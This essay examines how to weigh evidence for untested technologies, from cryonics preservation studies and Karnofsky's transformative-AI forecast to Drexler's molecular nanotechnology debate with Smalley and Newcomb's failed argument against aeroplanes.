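If the brain stores memories in its structure, researchers can ask whether preservation keeps that structure. A common standard is that the brain must be "traceable", meaning that someone can follow each connection in microscope images back to the neurons it joins.

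The usual cryonics method makes this hard to check because the cryoprotectants draw so much water out of the brain that it can lose half its weight, and everything in the images looks squashed together. In January 2026, Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine released a study of vitrified rabbit brains and samples from one human brain. According to the abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, they concluded that vitrification can preserve brains "with predominant retention of ultrastructural integrity", meaning that most of the fine structure survives.

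*Honey, I shrunk the brain* (2026), a detailed review of the study, is more cautious. The human samples came from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, so they are a realistic test. The cells regained their general shapes when the team partly rehydrated the samples, but the team then examined them only with a light microscope, which is too coarse to show whether the connections are traceable. The connections weren't clearly traceable in the rabbit images either. The team reported a way to wash out all the cryoprotectant without damage, but had not yet published the data.

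Another method does produce traceable brains. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026), the founder of Nectome, a company that sells brain preservation, describes how she first used aldehydes to lock the tissue in place and then added cryoprotectants slowly enough to avoid the shrinkage. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, whose foundation had offered a $100,000 prize for a traceable brain, watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days. He used tamper-proof stickers to protect the samples when he wasn't watching them, and later imaged randomly chosen pieces himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, agreed that she had won the prize.

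This is unusually good evidence, because the judges set the standard in advance and controlled the samples. But the method uses aldehydes, which kill tissue by any current medical standard, so nobody could revive such a brain just by warming it. The method preserves the brain's structure better, but relies even more on future technology to repair or copy it.

Hayworth's test also took place under ideal conditions, with animals that were alive when the procedure began. The law doesn't allow this for people. Nectome's founder says that after years of experiments on rats and pigs, her team found that they had to start within about twelve minutes of death. A pig brain preserved within this window appears traceable. In Hayworth's opinion, none of the human brains she preserved after an appreciable delay is traceable, including the best one, which came from a man who had died 90 minutes earlier.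 Nectome has an interest in this finding because its current service is designed to avoid the delay. But the finding is also disappointing for the founder's own work, and she had an outside expert check the images.

The table matches this evidence to what has to go right.

| What has to go right | Best partial evidence | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| The brain still contains the memories when preservation begins. | A pig brain preserved within minutes of death appears traceable, and a human brain preserved after 90 minutes does not. | Whether a brain that looks untraceable today still contains enough information to restore |
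| The procedure keeps them. | Nematodes kept a learned behaviour, slices of mouse brain kept the ability to strengthen connections, and aldehydes kept rabbit and pig brains traceable. | Whether a mammal remembers anything after vitrification |
| The patient stays cold for long enough. | A pig kidney worked after more than a year. Merkle calculates that background radiation would take about 6,000 years to reach a lethal dose. | Whether an organisation can look after patients for a century or more |
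| Somebody develops a way to revive them. | Researchers have revived worms, and kidneys that were healthy when they cooled them. | How to repair a human brain damaged by illness, death and preservation |
| Somebody uses it. | None of these experiments bears on this. | Whether people in the future will want to, and will have the means |

The 2025 and 2026 results mostly strengthen the case that the procedure can keep tissue alive or intact. They give much less support to the idea that anyone could repair a damaged human brain, and the evidence about delays counts against success in many real cases.

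### Merkle's 85% estimate

Merkle puts the probability that cryonics will succeed at 85% or higher, assuming that civilisation avoids disaster, that the patient gets at least a reasonably good cryopreservation, and that people develop molecular nanotechnology (machines that build and repair things molecule by molecule) more or less as he expects. The main remaining risk is dementia, which he estimates has about a 10% chance of destroying a significant part of the patient's memories before death.

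So 85% is the probability of success if all three assumptions hold. To get the overall probability, you have to multiply it by the probability that they do. Someone who gave each assumption a 50% chance, supposing that the ones before it held, would get:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Those three figures are only an illustration, but they happen to give a result close to the 10% that Sandberg gave as a rough guess on Practical Ethics. The two men may therefore disagree much less than a reader would think from comparing 85% with 10%.

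Merkle warns against multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. If a critic multiplies separate odds for the survival of civilisation, the survival of the cryonics organisation and the availability of money for revivals, the result will be too low, because an organisation that survives probably exists in a civilisation that survived and has money. The critic therefore has to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions held.

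Merkle's assumption about good preservation now looks the most doubtful. He says it is perhaps the most open to question, since relatives, coroners or logistics can cause delays. But he expects a delay of up to 16 hours to be much less risky than one of several days, partly because RNA and proteins in the brain hardly change in that time. Nectome's images suggest that the brain's connections become hard to trace much sooner. Merkle could reply that future methods might recover information that today's microscopes can't show. That may be true, but his argument would then rest more on what researchers expect and less on what they have measured.

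### When signing up is worth it

Suppose cryonics costs someone $100,000 over their lifetime, and they would value being revived at $5 million. Signing up is then worth the money if the chance of revival is above 2%, by the same calculation as for the flood barrier test. The threshold is low because the person has already died before being preserved, so they lose only money if cryonics fails. Yudkowsky's critics and Sandberg could agree on a 10% chance and still make different choices if they value revival differently. A young parent who needs the money for a mortgage might sensibly say no.

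The calculation changes if a person gives up more than money. Nectome's procedure has to begin within minutes of a planned death, so the company works with terminally ill people who have chosen medical aid in dying. Someone who died earlier in order to be preserved well would lose their remaining time if the procedure failed. That is closer to relying on the flood barrier than to testing it, and a small chance of revival would not justify dying early.

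### How good a forecast of transformative AI has to be

A forecast about 2060 also cannot be tested yet. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how good such a forecast has to be before people should take it seriously. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular AI that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

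Many people react to figures like these by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable first reaction, and that it usually comes from a prior probability. When a founder says her startup will be the next Google, for example, you think of all the startups that weren't. He therefore went through several ways of getting a prior for transformative AI, to see how much further evidence each would require.

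One prior uses only how long people have been trying without success. Under a rule of Laplace's, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after N straight failures is m / (N + m + 1). If you count each year since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as one failed attempt, then in 2021 the chance of success within 15 years was 15/81, or about 19%. If people had been trying for 2,000 years, it would have been less than 1%. Karnofsky relied on a report that used a more careful version of this method and also accounted for growth in the number of researchers and computing power. The report's best estimates for artificial general intelligence, a closely related idea, were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

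By Bayes' rule, raising a probability from 13% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7. Karnofsky's figure for 2060 therefore needed real evidence about AI, but far less than the milk-preserving crystal, which needed a likelihood ratio of 4.5 million.

Karnofsky had also claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, and the prior for that claim was less favourable. Because there are so many centuries, he thought a reasonable starting point was about one in 1,000, even after allowing for how unusual recent history has been. He conceded that this left him with a burden of proof. He then pointed to further signs that this century is special, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all of history before them.

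His standard is sensible for deciding what to study. Reading a forecast and funding research on it are small commitments compared with the effects transformative AI could have, so even a 10% chance is enough to justify them. A government would need much more than that to reorganise its economy around a predicted date.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who expect AI to transform society, whom they call "transformationalists", carry a "strong argumentative burden". The transformationalist position depends on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will keep accelerating. In their view, science can't prove the answers to any of these questions. They also doubt that surveys of experts help much. In one influential set of surveys, about 68% of the respondents came from conferences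 that the surveys' creators had run.

Part of this disagreement is about which claim is being judged. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think the transformation is inevitable from people who think it is only likely. The burden they describe is heaviest for "inevitable", because that claim rules out a "no" to any of the three questions. Karnofsky claimed only a probability. Someone who puts the chance by 2060 below 1% is also making a forecast and needs an argument for it.

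Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of such predictions, fitted a curve in which internet use levelled off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Karnofsky found that the overconfident predictions of human-level AI came mostly from 1956 to 1973, although AI has a reputation for hype.

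Some more recent forecasts of AI have been far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest that asked, among other things, how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. By the end of 2024 the best models were scoring above 90%.

This result makes it hard to dismiss a forecast on the grounds that people always expect too much of AI. It supports Karnofsky's own figures less strongly, because predicting a test score a year ahead is a different task from predicting a transformed world decades ahead, and his earliest date is still ten years away.

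## What the proponent of an untested design must supply

Deciding whether to fund or rely on a technology requires an estimate of its chance of working. When nobody has built the device, most of the evidence for that estimate has to come from the person proposing it. A good proposal contains:

1. a check that the design is consistent with the known laws of nature;
2. a mechanism for each step;
3. safety margins wide enough to absorb what nobody has measured;
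4. existence proofs (known cases, often from nature, that show a kind of thing to be possible), with a statement of where the comparison stops;
5. a list of what is still unknown;
6. a named test whose failure would count against the design.

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build products by directly controlling where atoms or molecules go, much as a robot arm places parts on an assembly line. The American engineer Eric Drexler has argued for it since 1981 and has tried to supply most of the items on this list. Scientists still disagree about how much he showed.

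### Known laws and a mechanism for each step

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) set out a route in three stages. Engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes. They would then assemble these proteins into machines that hold molecules in position while they react. Finally, those machines would build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until some collide in the right orientation. Drexler's machines would bring them together at a chosen spot, a process called mechanosynthesis.

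Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses the second generation of machines. Nobody could build them, so he needed another way to weed out bad designs. He rejected any design that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Chris Phoenix, an advocate of the technology, quotes this rule in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler called this kind of work "exploratory engineering" and described it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*.

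Many useless designs break no law of nature, so explaining the mechanism matters more than showing that a design breaks none. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists details that a serious proposal should give, including what computer controls the machine, how the arm works, which reactions happen at its tip, how raw materials get there, where the power comes from, and whether a wall separates the inside from the outside. Critics can find mistakes in a design this specific, which they can't do if the proposal says only that tiny robots will do the job.

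Drexler did give mechanisms for particular reactions. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces one for adding carbon to a workpiece. A tip carries a small, highly reactive carbon molecule and pushes it into a strained double bond. The tip then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the molecule to it, and pulls away to break the other.

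### Safety margins in place of tests

An engineer who can't test a design can allow for mistakes by claiming less for it. Drexler aimed only to find "lower bounds" on performance, meaning that some machine of a given kind could do at least as well as he calculated. He could therefore choose a clumsy design that was easy to analyse over a better one that wasn't.

One of the calculations in *Nanosystems* concerns vibration. At room temperature, heat makes every part of a machine jiggle, so an arm might deliver a molecule to the wrong place. Ward's World's *Nanotechnology* explains that for parts like these, heat matters far more than quantum uncertainty. In the simplest version of the calculation, the arm behaves like a spring with stiffness kₛ, and its typical displacement σ follows from:

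σ² = kT / kₛ

T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres. Two bonded carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, or 7.7 times σ. Displacements follow a bell curve, so the chance that the tip is off by at least that much at any one moment, in either direction along a given line, is about 1 in 70 trillion.

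This apparently enormous margin depends heavily on the arm's stiffness. If the arm were a quarter as stiff, σ would double and the chance would rise to about 1 in 8,500. A proponent should therefore say how wrong each input can be before the design fails. Drexler could argue that 10 newtons per metre was modest, since a single carbon–carbon bond has a stretching stiffness of about 440. But a long arm also bends, and the one in his design contained about 4 million atoms (Rintamaki, 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*).

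The calculation also shows only where the tip is, not whether the molecule on it will form the right bond there.

Even rare mistakes matter in a large product. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, points out that the chance of a mistake somewhere in a product is roughly the sum of the chances of a mistake in each part. Drexler cited an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion for DNA copying in some cells. A cubic micrometre of ordinary material contains about 100 billion atoms, so a machine with that error rate that placed them one by one would make about one mistake.

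He had two ways to deal with this. The first was to check the work. If a machine makes one error in 10,000 operations and its inspector misses one error in 10,000, an error gets through about once in 100 million operations. The second was to include spare parts, so that the product still works when some parts fail. Both are ordinary engineering, but the first needs an inspector that can tell a good part from a bad one at this scale.

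### What ribosomes show

Drexler's best evidence was the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It reads instructions copied from the cell's genes and joins amino acids in the order they specify. The chain then folds into a shape with nearly every atom in a definite place, and some of these proteins become parts of new ribosomes. The ribosome therefore shows that a machine can build things from molecules by following instructions.

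The ribosome works in water, joins one small family of molecules, and makes a floppy chain that has to fold by itself. It doesn't build diamond in a vacuum. Drexler acknowledged much of this in 1981, when he wrote that protein machines would be limited by their need for water and moderate temperatures. He proposed a second generation of machines to get around those limits. The ribosome is therefore strong evidence for protein machines, but much weaker evidence for what those machines were supposed to build.

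Drexler also considered the objection that if better molecular machines were possible, organisms would already use them. He replied that by the same reasoning, bone would be stronger than graphite composite, and nerves would carry signals faster than wires. Evolution can produce only what it can reach in small steps. This is a good answer, but if evolution couldn't have reached the second generation, there is no example of it in nature, and Drexler needs other evidence that it would work.

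### Unknowns, and a test that could fail

A list of unknowns helps a funder decide where to spend money first, and it shows that the proponent has looked for problems. Drexler acknowledged one large unknown when Senator Al Gore asked him what advances to expect by 2010. He said that he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery, but not the progress of a research programme that had a series of challenges to overcome. His calculations therefore supported a claim about what was possible, but not a forecast.

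Drexler was less clear about what would count against him. Phoenix says that scientists should check the work for specific errors and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try to use it, though he concedes that scientists needn't accept the idea. The New Atlantis (2004) went further and counted it in Drexler's favour that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. The lack of such a case counts for little unless capable people had looked hard for one.

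Naming a specific test would give a better reason for confidence. For mechanosynthesis, the proponent could specify one reaction, the tip, the temperature, the number of attempts and the error rate that the calculations predict. The proponent should also say beforehand what a failure would mean. Robert Freitas, Merkle's co-author, published a scheme for making a tool that could build diamond. The physicist Philip Moriarty doubted that the tip would grow into the pyramid shape it needed. Whether or not Moriarty was right, the scheme was specific enough for an outsider to criticize.

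### How to combine the steps

Suppose a design needs seven steps to succeed, and each has a 0.8 chance. If the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

If each step has a 0.5 chance, the result is about 0.008.

A plan with several stages can be unlikely to succeed even when each stage is likely to, and a proponent can easily overlook this. Drexler wrote in his 1981 paper that anyone who denies the feasibility of advanced molecular machinery must apparently maintain that nobody will ever be able to design proteins, that complex machines can't be made of them, or that protein machines can't build second-generation machines. He argued that each of these claims was hard to maintain. But someone who rejects all three claims can still doubt the plan, because giving each stage a 0.7 chance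 of success gives the whole plan a chance of only 0.7³, or about 0.34.

Alternative routes help the proponent. If engineers can do a step in two independent ways, each with a 0.5 chance, the step fails only if both do:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

With two such routes for each of the seven steps, the chance that the whole design works would rise from 0.008 to about 0.13. Drexler made this point without numbers when he said that each of his steps "can be accomplished in many ways".

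Steps and routes are rarely independent, though, and the connections between them can matter more than the individual figures.

| Case | What connects them | If independent | With the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, each with a 0.8 chance | All rely on one method of simulation. It has a 0.75 chance of being sound. If it is, each step has a 0.95 chance, and otherwise 0.35. | 0.21 | 0.52 |
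| Two routes to one step, each with a 0.5 chance | Both need the same tip. Somebody has a 0.6 chance of making it, and each route then has a 5 in 6 chance. | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Two steps, each with a 0.5 chance | One works only in water and the other only without it, and the design has to do both in the same place. | 0.25 | 0 |

As Merkle warned about cryonics, multiplying the probabilities of each step underestimates a chain's chance of success when the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For alternative routes that are linked in this way, treating them as independent overestimates the chance that at least one will work, because the second is likely to fail when the first does. In the bottom row, the two steps conflict, so progress on either one alone will not save the design.

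Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic by dividing the design into more steps without raising the chance given to each. If a sceptic splits each of the seven steps in half and still gives every half a 0.8 chance, the overall chance falls from 0.21 to 0.04, although the design has not changed. The two halves of a 0.8 step should have chances of about 0.89 each. Sceptics also tend to count only the route in the proposal and forget that engineers would try another if it failed.

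Proponents more often leave steps out. A plan that says "build the arm, then use it to build a factory" has only two steps, but the second involves solving hundreds of problems. Proponents may also list five versions of one idea as five separate routes. An honest estimate also includes some allowance for steps that nobody has thought of.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-like molecules of carbon), thought the reactions themselves would fail. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and replied, "The simple answer is never".

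Smalley gave two reasons. During a reaction, several nearby atoms pull on each atom, so he thought a robot would have to control all of them at once. It would need many fingers, about ten by Rintamaki's account. The "fat fingers" problem was that these fingers, which would themselves be made of atoms, wouldn't all fit in such a small space. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and wouldn't come off. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, Smalley wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

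Drexler, who had co-founded that institute, replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* published it that December with two letters from Smalley and another from Drexler.

Drexler's strongest reply was that his designs had no such fingers and didn't need them. He had proposed positioning reactive molecules, not single atoms. Because atoms are sticky, those in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing has to hold them individually. If a reaction gives the wrong product, an engineer can change the position, the molecules or the surrounding groups, or choose something else to make, so he didn't need every reaction to work. He later told Open Philanthropy that his proposal didn't include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

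In his strongest reply, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but said it usually wouldn't be the reaction you wanted. To get the right one, he said, you would need a large group of atoms around the molecules to guide them, which would be very much like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

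Smalley also argued that if Drexler's machine used enzymes, it would need water, and then it couldn't make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If it didn't use enzymes, it would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to find for centuries. This argument has the same form as the bottom row of the table, in that one step needs water and another can't have it. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that groups of atoms fixed beside the reacting molecules could do the work of both the water and the enzyme. Smalley's premise that enzymes need water was also too strong. The National Research Council later noted that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment.

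Drexler won the argument about fingers, but he did not refute Smalley's point about the short list. He answered it by pointing to the huge range of things chemists already make, including metals, semiconductors and diamond. But chemists make these in bulk, without positioning individual molecules. Experiments would have to show how many of the reactions they use would also work at the end of an arm, and neither man had the results.

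Smalley and Drexler also each inferred too much from what the other hadn't provided. Smalley took Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea couldn't work. Drexler said that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism. Their letters then turned from feasibility to other matters. Drexler said that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament, and Smalley accused him of scaring children.

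### What the National Research Council could assess

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the National Research Council's committee came close to providing one. Congress had asked the committee whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was feasible for manufacturing. The committee concluded that self-assembly was feasible for making materials and fairly simple devices. It then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

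The committee found the design hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had never been demonstrated experimentally. The technical arguments used accepted science, but the components existed only as computer models, and the tools to build them did not exist. A model can show that a structure would be stable once built without showing how to build it. In the committee's view, the arguments were not yet a research plan.

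The committee said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could eventually perform, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would work or how efficiently they would use energy. The first is Smalley's list, and the other three determine whether a factory of this kind would be worth having. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

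It compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. Advocates of nanotechnology like the first comparison, but people remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets worked, and most people have forgotten the visionaries whose machines didn't. The space elevator shows that careful analysis can also lead to a design that nobody can build decades later.

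### Experiments on placing atoms

The sticky fingers problem, at least, was not a general barrier. In 1990 researchers at IBM used the extremely sharp tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. The atoms were only weakly attached to a nickel surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2000 another team used such a tip to carry out all the steps of a simple organic reaction. In 2003, the year of the letters, a Japanese team used an atomic force microscope to pick single silicon atoms off a silicon surface and put silicon atoms back. This was closer to what Drexler had in mind, because the atoms were strongly bonded and the tip moved them mechanically. The team worked at about −195 °C in a very good vacuum.

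Rintamaki, a student trying to repeat that experiment, describes a dark age after it. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but he found no published experiments that directly followed it up. Later teams moved atoms in other ways and stored a kilobyte of data by arranging them on a surface. In 2021 and 2023, researchers published two studies of how a tip could repeatedly move atoms up and down, which it would have to do to build anything three-dimensional. Rintamaki wrote that, as of 2024, nobody had made a motor by mechanosynthesis.

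Chemists made more progress with machines that work in liquids. *Rise of the Molecular Machines* describes one from 2013 that travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them. The review calls it a "(very!) primitive analogue" of the ribosome. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) reports a molecule that moves a short chain of amino acids from one site to another. Both are molecular machines, but they belong to the second of Drexler's three stages, not the third. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) reports little success in producing working machines of the hard, non-biological kind he envisaged.

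If Rintamaki is right that government money went almost entirely to other kinds of nanotechnology, more than 30 years without an assembler is only modest evidence that one is impossible. It is much stronger evidence against predictions that one would be built soon.

### Which burdens Drexler met

Drexler showed that his idea deserved serious examination, which is all that the burden of production requires. The best evidence for this comes from a critic, the physicist Richard Jones, who preferred designs closer to biology. He concluded in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that the book contained no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals didn't obviously break physical laws. His doubts were about uncertainties in the science and the huge gap between existing tools and Drexler's machines.

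Drexler was also right about the first of his three stages. In 1981 chemists couldn't predict how natural proteins fold, and many would have said that they had no hope of designing new ones until they could. He argued that design was easier because designers could choose proteins that fold predictably. A protein with 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. That doesn't show that anyone could find one, but people did, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. The doubter who gave each stage a 0.7 chance should now give the plan about 0.49, since only two uncertain stages remain.

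For the third stage, he gave good reasons to think that a stiff arm could reach the right place, and the silicon experiment showed that a tip can move strongly bonded atoms. He didn't show that enough reactions would work, that errors would be rare enough or that anyone could get from protein machines to diamond ones. His claim that some such machine is possible is therefore plausible but unproven. His claims about performance, such as a million operations per second from each device, are much less secure, because they depend on what the National Research Council said nobody could predict.

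Drexler's wording sometimes hid the difference between a prediction and a measurement. Rintamaki describes a note on tenses in the preface to *Nanosystems* as distinguishing what "would be" from what "will be". But in his 2003 letter, Drexler wrote that positional control "will enable" reactions at megahertz frequencies, as reliably as the switching in a computer. A reader could easily think that somebody had measured this.

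The proponent had supplied enough evidence to justify a small grant for experiments, but a national programme to build the factories needed much more. The cheapest way to get it would be to find out how long Smalley's list is, which doesn't require an assembler. A laboratory with a suitable microscope could choose ten reactions that the calculations favour, attempt each a thousand times and count how often the right atoms end up in the right place.

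## What the sceptic must supply

When Smalley answered "never", he denied that Drexler's robots could exist, so he needed an argument that covered every design. Most objections to untested technologies are weaker and need less support. Sceptics err when they support one objection and then claim to have established a stronger one.

| Objection | What it establishes, if it is right | What the sceptic owes | What answers it |
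|---|---|---|---|
| "You haven't shown that it works." | Nobody has to accept the claim yet. | The reason for the doubt | Evidence or an argument for the claim |
| "This step lacks a mechanism." | The proposal is incomplete. | Which step it is, and why the design needs it | A mechanism, or a design that does without the step |
| "This measured limit blocks this design." | This design won't work. | The measurement, and a calculation that puts the design beyond the limit | A better measurement, a mistake in the calculation, or a changed design |
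| "A law or theorem blocks every design." | Nobody will ever build it. | The law, and a reason to think that it covers every design | A design that the law doesn't cover, or a working example |

A law of nature can sometimes justify the claim that a technology will never work. In 1851 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote that no "self-acting machine, unaided by any external agency" could carry heat from one body to a hotter one, a statement reprinted in Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*. If an inventor offers you a fridge that runs without power, you can reject it without looking at the drawings. An ordinary fridge also moves heat from a cold place to a warmer one, but the law allows this because the fridge draws power from outside.

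A proof that something is impossible holds only under certain conditions. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but you can do it if you make two marks on the ruler.

An impossibility argument needs both a law and the assumption that every possible design falls under it. Sceptics usually get the law right, so a mistake is more likely to be in the assumption, which people often make without noticing.

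### Newcomb's argument against aeroplanes

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb used the angle problem as an example of a proved impossibility, without mentioning the compass or the ruler. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, asked whether inventors could build a flying machine without some revolutionary discovery, such as how to control gravity. His main argument was about size. Suppose two flying machines are exactly alike, except that one is twice as long, wide and high as the other. Compared with the smaller machine, the larger one has:

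- 2³ = 8 times the weight;
- 2² = 4 times the wing area;
- 8/4 = 2 times as much weight on each square metre of wing.

Newcomb argued that a flying machine doubled in every dimension would weigh eight times as much, but its engine would have more than four and less than eight times the power, leaving less power for each kilogram. Thinner wings would save weight but lose strength. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man, but the Wright brothers flew 27 months later without either.

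The arithmetic was right. The trouble starts with what it leaves out, which is speed. The lift on a wing is:

lift = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the wing area, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. To hold up twice the weight on each square metre, v² must double, so the larger machine must fly about 1.41 times as fast. The power it needs is its drag multiplied by its speed. For two machines of the same shape, drag is proportional to weight, so the larger one needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11 times the power. Newcomb's larger engine supplies less than eight times the power, so he was right that an enlarged copy is at a disadvantage.

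Newcomb's calculation shows that greater size is a disadvantage, but it doesn't give a size at which flight becomes impossible. To establish such a limit, he would have needed the power of a real engine and the weight of a real wing, and he would have had to show that no better ones were available.

He also assumed that the larger machine had to be a copy of the smaller one. The Wrights used a different design from a watchmaker's model, with cloth stretched over a wooden frame and wires bracing one wing against another. They also used a petrol engine, while Newcomb's calculation was about steam. With its pilot, their machine weighed about 340 kilograms and had 47 square metres of wing, or about 7 kilograms per square metre. A loaded Boeing 747 carries roughly 100 times as much weight per square metre, which is possible because it takes off much faster and has better-shaped wings.

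Newcomb had said he would be more hopeful if there were a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, so aluminium already nearly met the weight condition. It was not stiff enough, but the Wrights got stiffness from the frame.

Some of the evidence against Newcomb was available when he wrote. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before a fatal crash in 1896, so people knew that a wing of manageable size could support a man. His glides also undermined Newcomb's claim that a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird" as soon as its engine stopped.

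Newcomb had a reasonable objection to one family of designs, but he presented it as an objection to all of them. *The Independent* published another article by him in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, describes the rule about cubes as "a law of nature which we are bound to accept". The rule is correct, but engineers can change a machine's design when they enlarge it. Everything in the Wrights' machine was known in 1901. Yet Newcomb had thought it demonstrated that "no possible combination of known substances", machines and forces would let people fly long distances, as Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled after the pilot Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911.

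Newcomb also objected in his 1903 article that one step lacked a mechanism. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asks how the pilot is going to stop. He argued that only speed holds the aeroplane up, so it will fall as soon as it slows down, and he thought no inventor had solved this even on paper. The question was fair, but he imagined a speed of several hundred feet per second, and the Wrights flew at about 45 and landed on wooden skids. Pilots land by tilting the wings up as the plane slows, which maintains lift until they are almost on the ground. Newcomb had considered tilting and objected that it increases the resistance, but that resistance helps a landing pilot slow down.

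He wasn't hostile to flight as such. According to Today in Science History, the same article said that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to find natural forces that would carry us between continents faster than a bird. But The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that, nearly five years after the first flight, he still didn't share the public's impression of great progress.

### What Kelvin wrote about flying

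Lists of foolish predictions often include Newcomb alongside Lord Kelvin, who is supposed to have said in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Today in Science History calls this a misquotation with no known authentic source. MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, still prints it, along with a remark that Kelvin did make.

The real remark comes from a letter of December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, a flight enthusiast who had been experimenting with kites. Kelvin wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", that he expected no good results from the trials he had heard of, and that he would not care to join the Aeronautical Society. His strong doubts turned out to be misplaced, but he didn't say that flying machines were impossible, as the misquotation has it, or argue that they were.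 He didn't owe anyone a proof, because he was only explaining his doubts while declining to join a society.

### Famous wrong sceptics are a selected sample

People use stories like these to dismiss other sceptics. *Historical Perspective*, an essay on a website named after Johann Bessler's supposed perpetual-motion wheel, recounts Newcomb's mistake, presumably to suggest that experts may be equally wrong about the wheel.

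Collections of failed predictions can't support this. One on a website of Turkey's Bilkent University includes Newcomb, the false Kelvin quotation and a 1936 claim that no rocket would ever leave the Earth's atmosphere. Hardly anyone collects experts' correct verdicts, because an invention that never worked isn't amusing. If experts had called 1,000 proposed inventions impossible and been right about 950 of them, a list of their mistakes would contain only the other 50, and a reader would think that experts are always wrong.

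The predictions in Newcomb's 1901 article are a slightly fairer sample, because he made them before anyone knew how they would turn out.

| What Newcomb said in 1901 | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Airships that float would not become ordinary carriers of passengers and freight. | Right, apart from a few decades of limited service |
| No machine could fly a man about without a new metal or a new force. | Wrong |
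| Flying from Boston to New York would hardly be quicker or cheaper than taking the train. | Wrong about the speed |
| The human eye would never see a molecule. | Right about the unaided eye, but microscopes that don't rely on light now make pictures of molecules |

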